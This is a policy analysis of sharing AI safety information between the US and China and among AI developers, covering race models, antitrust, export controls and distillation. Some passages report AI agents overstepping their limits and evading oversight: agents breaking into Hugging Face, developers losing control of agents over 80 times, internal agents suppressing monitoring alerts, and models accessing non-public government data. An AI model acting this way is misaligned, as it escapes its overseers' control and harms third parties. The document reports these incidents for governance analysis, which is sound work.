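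Knowledge about AI already moves between the United States and China. Researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. Governments have done far less. The two presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held a meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November the presidents agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

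Withholding something that a joint paper has already published gains nothing. Researchers and companies must also follow rules, such as checking partners against sanctions lists and reporting certain investments. But Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these rules address the specifics of a particular technology. So a researcher can establish that a partner is legitimate and still not know whether a test of an AI model's hacking ability is safe to send.

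### Judging one item

Bucknall and colleagues assess cooperation by four risks: that it advances AI capabilities in general, that it helps a rival catch up, that it exposes other secrets, and that it gives the rival an opportunity to do harm. They deliberately leave the benefits aside. To decide about a single item, an exchange also has to ask what the item is good for and whether a mistake would be permanent. That gives five questions:

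1. **Which forecast or safeguard would it improve?** Someone should be able to name a person who would decide differently after receiving it. If nobody can, there is no reason to accept any risk.
2. **Would it advance dangerous capabilities?** This includes gains for everyone and gains for the recipient alone, compared with what the recipient already has or will soon discover.
3. **Would it expose secrets?** Estimating the damage that AI could do to a country's power grid, for example, may require details of the grid.
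4. **Would it give the recipient a chance to do harm?** A partner with access to a shared system could insert a backdoor.
5. **Can the sender take it back?** Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it, but some information becomes harmless with time.

If an answer is worrying, the sender can look for a reduced version and repeat the questions. Answering them requires engineers, who can recognise a gain in capability, and officials, who know which facts are secret. The Geneva meeting stalled because political and technical counterparts were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which recommends that delegations include both.

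Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research for the four risks they had identified. The areas include verification, which means methods of checking claims about AI, such as how much computing a training run used. They also include protocols (written procedures and standards) and infrastructure (shared computers and software).

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Chance to do harm |
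|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, but don't advise against the other two. A country that helps build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Developing the tool openly and paying people to find flaws would reduce that risk. Protocols don't involve access to anyone's systems, but states and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

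The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and how much is exposed varies widely within each area. Testing whether a model can attack a network may expose far more than testing whether it produces biased answers, which exposes almost nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. It names some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation. It cites Bucknall and colleagues on this point, so it is not independent support. It is also less cautious than they are about evaluations.

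### Sharing less

**Aggregation** means giving a range or a combined figure. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so telling a forecaster only that a model took between 10^26 and 10^27 operations to train leaves a range equal to 20 months of growth. A twofold range would equal six months. Combining several developers' figures protects each of them, but it can hide the developer with the riskiest system, as in the earlier example of pooled failure records.

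**Delay** makes shared information less useful when things change quickly, as they usually do in AI. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month-old time horizon understates the current one by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. A forecaster can correct for a known delay by extending the trend, but will learn of any break in the trend six months late.

**Redaction** removes the dangerous passages and leaves the rest. A developer may also want to remove bad news, so forecasters can't assume that the missing passages resemble those that remain. The terms on which an assessor such as METR accepts redactions therefore matter. It helps if the assessor sees the full text and states whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

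**Sharing the method without the test items** lets testers in two countries use the same software and scoring rules but write their own questions. Neither country has to send dangerous questions abroad, and developers can't inflate their scores by training models on the answers. But the results are harder to compare, because a ten-point difference may only mean that one country wrote harder questions. A panel of open-weight models like the one Costa proposes could measure the difference in difficulty, but converting scores precisely might take two or three dozen models.

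In **outside testing**, the model stays on the developer's computers while the tester sends it questions and receives answers. Bucknall and colleagues report early evidence that a secure computing environment can also keep the tester's questions private. Forecasters get an independent result, but only for the version tested. The tester usually can't see how customers use the model, and can't repeat the test after the developer withdraws the model.

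### Six items

The table applies the five questions to an exchange between rival countries. Close allies might reasonably share more.

| Item | What it improves | Main danger | Can the sender take it back? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Forecasts based on computing power | Reveals a developer's scale and efficiency | No, but it soon goes out of date | Share as a narrow range |
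| Evaluation protocol | Comparison of test results | May contain techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities | No | Share the procedure, and withhold sensitive items and techniques |
| Incident summary | Estimates of rare failures, and other developers' safeguards | Imitation, and clues to capabilities | No | Share quickly, without the steps needed to repeat it |
| Details of an unfixed vulnerability | Repairs | Immediate attack | No, but a repair removes most of the danger | Send only to those who can fix it |
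| Model weights | Independent tests that anyone can repeat | The recipient gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards | No | Withhold, and offer outside testing |
| Training method | Safety of other developers' models | Better models for a rival | No | Share only if the gain is almost entirely in safety |

Knowing a model's total training compute does little to help anyone build one. If the figure is shared together with test scores, however, it shows how efficiently the developer trains, which competitors would like to know. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that states also exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities, so that each can judge whether a rival is close to a catastrophically dangerous system. Data centre locations need to be assessed separately, because they could help a saboteur and do not help track trends in compute.

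Deciding whether to share an evaluation protocol is hardest on the subjects where sharing would be most useful. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate 12 topics for official talks. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats were among those rated highest for value and feasibility combined. But a detailed test on these subjects is likely to contain secrets. The parts of a protocol can still be judged separately. It is safe to share how many attempts a model gets and who checks the answers, but not a list of the steps in making a pathogen. Bucknall and colleagues describe a technique that falls in between. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, so the instruction is useful both to testers and to anyone who wants a stronger model. Sheehan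 advises discussing broader approaches to testing when the technical details are too risky to share.

An incident summary can give forecasters the details they need to pool failure records without including instructions for repeating the incident. It can still reveal that a model has a new ability, so the sender may have to describe the harm more precisely than the ability behind it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what kinds of information are in scope and setting enforceable handling rules, levels of access and limits on use. It also puts speed ahead of completeness. An incomplete warning can protect others immediately, and statisticians can wait for the corrected version.

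The people who can fix a vulnerability may be in the rival country. American security researchers recently found AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, China's main messaging app, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Keeping such a flaw secret from the app's maker leaves users exposed, while publishing it early helps attackers. Whoever finds the flaw should therefore tell the maker privately and publish the details only after the maker has released a repair and users have had time to install it. Until then, forecasters can use a count of unfixed flaws by severity. The former officials in Kimmel's poll gave only two topics, nuclear risk and closing flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of progress.

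Model weights are harder to take back than any other item. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone who has the weights can copy them indefinitely and remove the safeguards with a little further training. Well-meaning users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Licence terms offer little protection. People allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The paper proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with several levels of release between fully closed and fully open. If a developer has already published the weights, sending them to a rival adds no danger, and the exchange should use them freely for joint tests.

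A training method is hard to share in a safer form. If a developer announces only that a method works, competitors still learn which direction to try. They may well discover the method anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up.

### Whether to share with a rival at all

Some critics would reject the exercise because they regard cooperation with China as a security risk in itself. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic point to a 2006 agreement that put a reactor design by the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, organisations tied to the Chinese government stole technical data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. De la Bruyère and Picarsic expect Beijing to offer cooperation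 on AI safety in return for access to American technology and then break its promises. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to catch up in capability. It also accuses China of smuggling chips and of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The Westinghouse case is good evidence against sharing designs. The closest equivalents in AI are weights and training methods, which the procedure would mostly withhold. The case is much weaker evidence against sharing incident summaries, because nobody can build a competing product from them. Refusing to hold a safety exchange also would not stop smugglers or people who distill models, since they don't need one.

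But the procedure doesn't address some of the critics' concerns. Guest and Williams leave espionage against people who attend meetings out of their analysis, so a meeting on a topic they list as low-risk may still be risky to attend. A government can also demand concessions for taking part. Sheehan recommends keeping safety talks separate from bargaining over chips, and walking away if Chinese officials want only to bargain.

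David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that the United States does not trust China and cannot verify that it would honour a commitment on AI. Sheehan agrees that trust is unrealistic but considers it unnecessary. Experts in a serious conversation can often tell whether the other side has thought about a risk, even if they can't be sure that it will act. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) says that shared interests have sustained the institution's unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts without mutual trust.

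An impression of competence is of limited use to forecasters, though, because they can't turn it into a failure rate. They should give more weight to what they can check, such as a score on an open-weight model, than to a rival's count of its own internal incidents. Even partial information could help, because little is public. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume the worst. But formal models of AI races give conflicting results on whether knowing more about a rival's capabilities makes a race safer.

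An account linked to Chinese state media warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The account called for the United States to show first that safety rules bind American companies equally. If American experts alone decide what is safe to share, Chinese officials will have some reason to see their decisions as part of that attempt. Chinese officials could draw on experience to help make these decisions, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined in early 2025 already required some form of incident reporting.

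## Why developers and governments hold information back

A developer may keep a fact to itself even when sharing it would put nobody in danger. Competitors might use it to catch up, plaintiffs might use it in court, or the government might forbid the company to send it abroad. Another reason for caution is that formal models of technology races differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know more about each other. Comparing the models' assumptions helps show which kinds of information an exchange should handle carefully.

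### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

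Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose two teams have µ = 2 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each expects to win half the time. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when *se*/µ = 1/2. With these numbers *s* is 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

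If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e* + 1), which is *x*/2 here, so weaker teams take more risk. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore has to accept less safety to keep its lead.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
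|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's position removes the risk when the rival is far behind, but quadruples it when two strong teams are close. The averages also depend on how much skill matters and how hostile the teams are. When both are lower (µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5), the average risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

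Complete ignorance is the safest case in the model. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their AI systems constantly, so they can no longer be ignorant in this way.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. The state with the higher score now wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *d* is its lead and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. In their main example, making both sides' capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little,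 and two states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change.

Information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the race to launch satellites by revealing that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower made the speed of the American satellite programme a priority only after Sputnik, and the first American satellite flew four months later.

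Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. The missile race also involved a lie, Nikita Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Passing on a rival's account of its own progress can do more harm than withholding it if nobody can check the account.

### How the models fit today's market

Both models assume a race with a single finish line. In practice, AI companies sell one AI system after another, several make money at once, and a company that is behind can still cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. The danger was greater in that version because each state received only part of the benefit of its own caution.

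Precautions don't always slow developers down. Some safety training makes models more useful, and accidents cause delays. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

AI companies' knowledge of each other falls between the cases in the models. They can test a competitor's public AI model as soon as it comes out, but they have to guess about its internal ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be decisive when a technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. If they are right, publishing the exact positions of several closely matched developers could encourage those developers to cut corners.

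But in both models each side chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research even without an agreement. In between, restraint is possible but depends on each firm expecting that if it speeds up, the other will race.

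Secrecy weakens this threat. Suppose firms doing safety research advance at half their top speed, and each keeps its models hidden for six months before release. A firm that cheats can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, firms stop holding back if this delay exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

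Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh had reached a more mixed result in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which considers firms that can stop developing but can't start again. If news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until a disaster happens. But faster news also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. So if the firms trust each other only moderately, a small increase in openness can make the outcome worse, while a large increase can improve it.

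The models' results differ largely because they make different assumptions about what rivals can do with the information. In a race with one decision, learning that a rival is close is a reason to take risks. In a longer contest, it also lets each side punish the other for speeding up. An exchange that reveals positions should therefore do so quickly, repeatedly and with outside checks, since a single disclosure is most like the one-decision race, where the information encourages risk-taking.

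All four models concern knowledge of how advanced or active a rival is. None covers reports of accidents or failed safeguards, so they are not a reason to withhold those reports. Sharing can even be part of a bargain to avoid a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares other technical discoveries with a weaker rival, which agrees in return to stay out of one dangerous kind of technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, this bargain works only for certain gaps in capability between the two.

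### Trade secrets

US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information permanently ends the protection. A developer can share it under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, but if it sends training data or methods abroad, it has to rely on foreign courts to enforce the agreement, so its lawyers may well prefer to send nothing.

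The usual remedy is to give an outside assessor confidential access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let in independent evaluators such as METR. According to Holland & Knight, the evaluators would have continuing access to internal systems, training and safety practices, much as employees do.

Amodei's plan protects secrets but makes the evaluator's conclusions hard for others to check. An evaluator that works inside several companies learns all their secrets, so one careless or dishonest employee could do a lot of damage. If a developer can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator also has a reason to soften its criticism. The plan is still easier to reconcile with competition law than direct exchanges between developers, as long as the evaluator doesn't pass one company's plans to another.

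### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors that exchange plans may start to match each other's, even if nobody proposes it, so lawyers worry about these exchanges as well as formal agreements.

A 2014 statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department is a rough guide to what AI developers can share under antitrust law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered well-designed sharing of technical data on cyber threats unlikely to break the law. They distinguished such data from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. By that standard, developers could exchange incident summaries and details of software flaws fairly safely. Forecasters also need training compute figures and release dates to predict the next jump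 in capability, but these are risky for competitors to exchange directly because compute is a large part of a developer's costs and a release date is a strategic plan.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, which goes well beyond permission to exchange data. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any developer who has a concern.

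Officials from both administrations think companies can already share safety information, but the companies still have some reason to be nervous. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the commentary *The "Safety" Cartel*. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

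A company can describe a proposed exchange to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. A favourable answer covers only that exchange and doesn't bind private plaintiffs or competition authorities in Europe and China. Existing laws on joint research offer only partial protection, which Congress could strengthen. But a broad antitrust exemption might let the largest companies set safety standards that smaller competitors can't meet.

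Sharing information only within a private group raises a similar problem. *The "Safety" Cartel* gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners use its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. The partners share technical information and can use a model that their competitors can't. According to an analysis in ProMarket, this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act.

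An exchange can reduce these risks by admitting any developer that meets published conditions. It can also send sensitive figures to a neutral body that returns only totals or ranges. This requires enough contributors, because with only two companies, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

Government encouragement is of limited help in getting companies to share information. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to meet regularly and set safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Companies attending the meetings must therefore consider that a regulator may later ask for their records.

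### Legal liability and the California suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents.

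OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company may not have volunteered this, because the office had subpoenaed it in October. The state also uses material that OpenAI published. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says Bonta cited the company's report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

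California's suit against OpenAI could punish disclosure in practice, although its legal claims concern unsafe testing and misleading statements, and Bonta also complains about the company's "lack of transparency". By that reasoning, a company that hid more would be in greater trouble if the state found out, but the state might not find out. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. If that is true, California may have sued the developer with the best-documented failures rather than the worst ones. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't have comparable counts of failures from other developers.

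The penalties for individual incidents would be small, since California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations very differently. The state also seeks the profits from the alleged misconduct and court orders changing how OpenAI works, which could cost far more. No court has ruled on the claims, and other developers will probably react before one does. If they voluntarily report fewer incidents, that would be an early sign that the suit has discouraged disclosure.

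One remedy would be a law that keeps a company's report of an AI incident out of court but leaves victims free to sue with other evidence. This would go further than the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shielded companies from lawsuits over the act of sharing threat data under its rules. It would work well enough when the victim has its own records, as Hugging Face did. But when an incident happens inside a developer's test environment, there may be no other evidence, and the protection would come close to immunity.

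A country's legal protection for what developers report also doesn't apply abroad. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. An American law that kept OpenAI's account of this out of American courts would not stop an Australian regulator from using it. Developers that report to an international exchange would need either similar protection in every country that receives the report or an exchange that removes their names.

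### Classified information

A government can forbid disclosure by classifying information. US law treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produces it. A developer that tests whether its model can help design such weapons may therefore produce results that most of its staff aren't allowed to read.

Secrecy can also spread as a technology becomes more promising. Physicists in several countries published important findings on nuclear fission in open journals. Around 1940, when a bomb began to look feasible, American scientists started concealing their results, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A government that sees AI as decisive for its security may classify work that companies now publish.

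Agencies can write an unclassified summary alongside each secret report. It might give the model version, the date, the kind of testers and a conclusion, for example that the model offered no useful help beyond public sources. Forecasters could use it, but they couldn't check the reasoning, and the agency keeping the details secret would also choose what the summary included. Security clearances for foreign testers solve this problem among close allies, but not between the United States and China.

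### Export rules

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

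The government didn't publish the order, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the company's account, officials were worried about a way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It also said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports. By the end of June, the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

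The order restricted access to the models as well as copies of them, so a similar order would obstruct even outside testing. A tester in Kenya, or even in Britain, a close American ally, would need a licence to send a model a single question.

Export rules can also make confidential sharing harder than publication. US controls generally don't cover technical information that anyone can read. A developer may find it legally simpler to publish a test method on its website than to send it privately to a foreign institute, even if sending it privately would be safer.

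Governments could issue licences in advance for named institutes and specified kinds of tests, so that joint work could continue during a dispute. But a government could withdraw a licence, probably when an independent test would be most useful. Licences would also favour allies' institutes, and might exclude those in some of the countries most exposed to a fault.

### Distillation and distrust

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 the companies had used bulk queries, specially written prompts and networks of fraudulent accounts to extract restricted abilities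 and hidden reasoning from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

US agencies believe that Beijing probably knew Chinese AI firms were copying AI technology, and that the copying strengthened China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). Anthropic has separately accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

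China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies use too, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. This response does not settle whether the six companies did what the agencies describe. Distillation itself is legal, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about unauthorised access and scale, and the ministry gave no details on either. The American agencies gave more details than they had before, but they too represent one side of a rivalry.

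The agencies advised developers to check customers' identities, watch for unusual use and move suspected copiers to weaker models. They acknowledged that this could affect legitimate users. Safety testers are especially likely to be affected because they open new accounts, send thousands of similar questions and ask about dangerous subjects. If a developer moved a foreign institute to a weaker model without telling it, the institute would publish a score for the wrong model. Registering testers with the developer would prevent this, but the developer would then know when they were testing its model. Testers would still need some anonymous accounts to check that ordinary customers get the same treatment.

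Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, requires large numbers of those answers. Preventing it is a good reason to control access to models and full transcripts, especially those containing hidden reasoning, but not to withhold test scores or incident counts.

American officials also want to keep their country ahead. On the day of the accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to the Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). An account linked to Chinese state media had already voiced the suspicion that American safety proposals are a trap, and such remarks support it. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power and using distillation as a pretext to suppress competitors, and promised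 countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

China's foreign ministry nevertheless called for more cooperation on AI, and the agencies made their accusation while the two governments were preparing for talks. Neither government has ruled out exchanging information, but each has reason to suspect that the other wants the exchange for its own advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research harder. That secrecy leaves each side to guess how far ahead the other is, as the United States did with Soviet missiles.

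### Whether secrecy protects safety or a lead

The best argument that secrecy improves safety comes from the race model. In its two-team example, a leader that is 1.2 points ahead takes every precaution. If a rival steals the leader's methods and cuts the lead to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 80%. Guarding model weights and training methods may therefore make the race safer, besides keeping dangerous tools from people who would misuse them.

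This depends on the leader using its advantage to take precautions, as it does in the model. A real company may instead use it to gain customers or extend its lead. OpenAI did slow down in the summer of 2026, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

Critics suspect that safety is often an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. According to the ProMarket analysis of Project Glasswing, AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to their models. A company can exaggerate a danger and still be right to withhold something, so these criticisms don't settle whether withholding is justified in any particular case.

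Asking who would gain from a fact helps explain why it is withheld. Model weights would help both competitors and attackers, so keeping them secret protects both safety and profit. A release date or a compute figure would mostly help competitors, although models of AI races give some reason for caution about sharing it when companies are close. The number of times a developer lost control of its agents would help neither group much, so keeping it secret mainly protects the company's reputation and its position in court. If a developer refuses the same information to an assessor that is bound to secrecy and sells no competing product, fear of competitors explains very little of the refusal.

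## Getting information from AI developers

A developer may never share a fact it has no good reason to keep secret, because nobody has required it to. Information about frontier AI leaves companies in four main ways: the company promises to share it, a law requires the company to share it, an outside assessor examines the company, or competitors share it with one another. These routes differ in what information they give a forecaster in another country and in whether anyone can check it.

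| Route | What it yields | Who sees it | Can anyone check it? | Does it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Safety policies and some test results | Mostly the public | Rarely | Yes, if the company publishes it |
| Law | Incident reports, risk summaries, technical documents | The regulator, and the public in part | The regulator, within its powers | The published part does, and the rest seldom |
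| Third-party assessment | Judgements based on unreleased models and internal records | The assessor, and the public after redaction | The assessor checks the company, but few can check the assessor | The public report does |
| Exchange among companies | Attacks, flaws and worrying capabilities | Members | Other members, sometimes | Only to members abroad |

### What companies have promised

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In one commitment, the companies agreed to share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each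 company met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Four of the indicators concerned information sharing. All 16 companies belonged to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But joining a forum is easy and doesn't show that a company shared any information. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably passed on information about risks. Nine had shared information with other companies. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shared non-public information with a government, under agreements that let the US institute test their models.

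Wang and colleagues acknowledge a large limitation in their method, which is that they counted only what companies had made public. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything. A company that privately briefed officials every month would have scored zero. The scores fairly reflect what outsiders can confirm, but they are a poor guide to what companies did.

A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), rated what 12 companies promised to do in the safety frameworks they published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for sharing information with other companies and governments varied much more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90%, Amazon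 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 got 25% or less, typically because they wrote that they "may" share something, or didn't name a recipient.

OpenAI scored 10% here, but it met all four indicators for information sharing in the first study. The two results can both be right, because Wang and colleagues looked for things a company had done, while Stelling and colleagues assessed what one document committed it to do. Commitments matter more to a forecaster who wants the same figure every quarter, because a company can easily stop sharing information it never promised to share. But companies can also drop commitments. The February 2025 version of xAI's framework included a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, and the August version did not.

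Even in their best promises, companies favour their home governments. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard, and G42 promised to give more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic also promised to tell bodies such as AI safety institutes about worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which could include institutes abroad. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

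The White House returned to voluntary promises in September 2026 with an accord on "super intelligence", which six companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Boards may well learn more about their own companies as a result. But forecasters can't use the reports to the board unless the companies also publish them, and if the auditors use different methods, their results will be hard to compare.

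### What American and European law requires

A legal duty still applies when a company would rather say nothing. Three sets of rules matter most for the leading American developers.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting incidents | Reports on internal use | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
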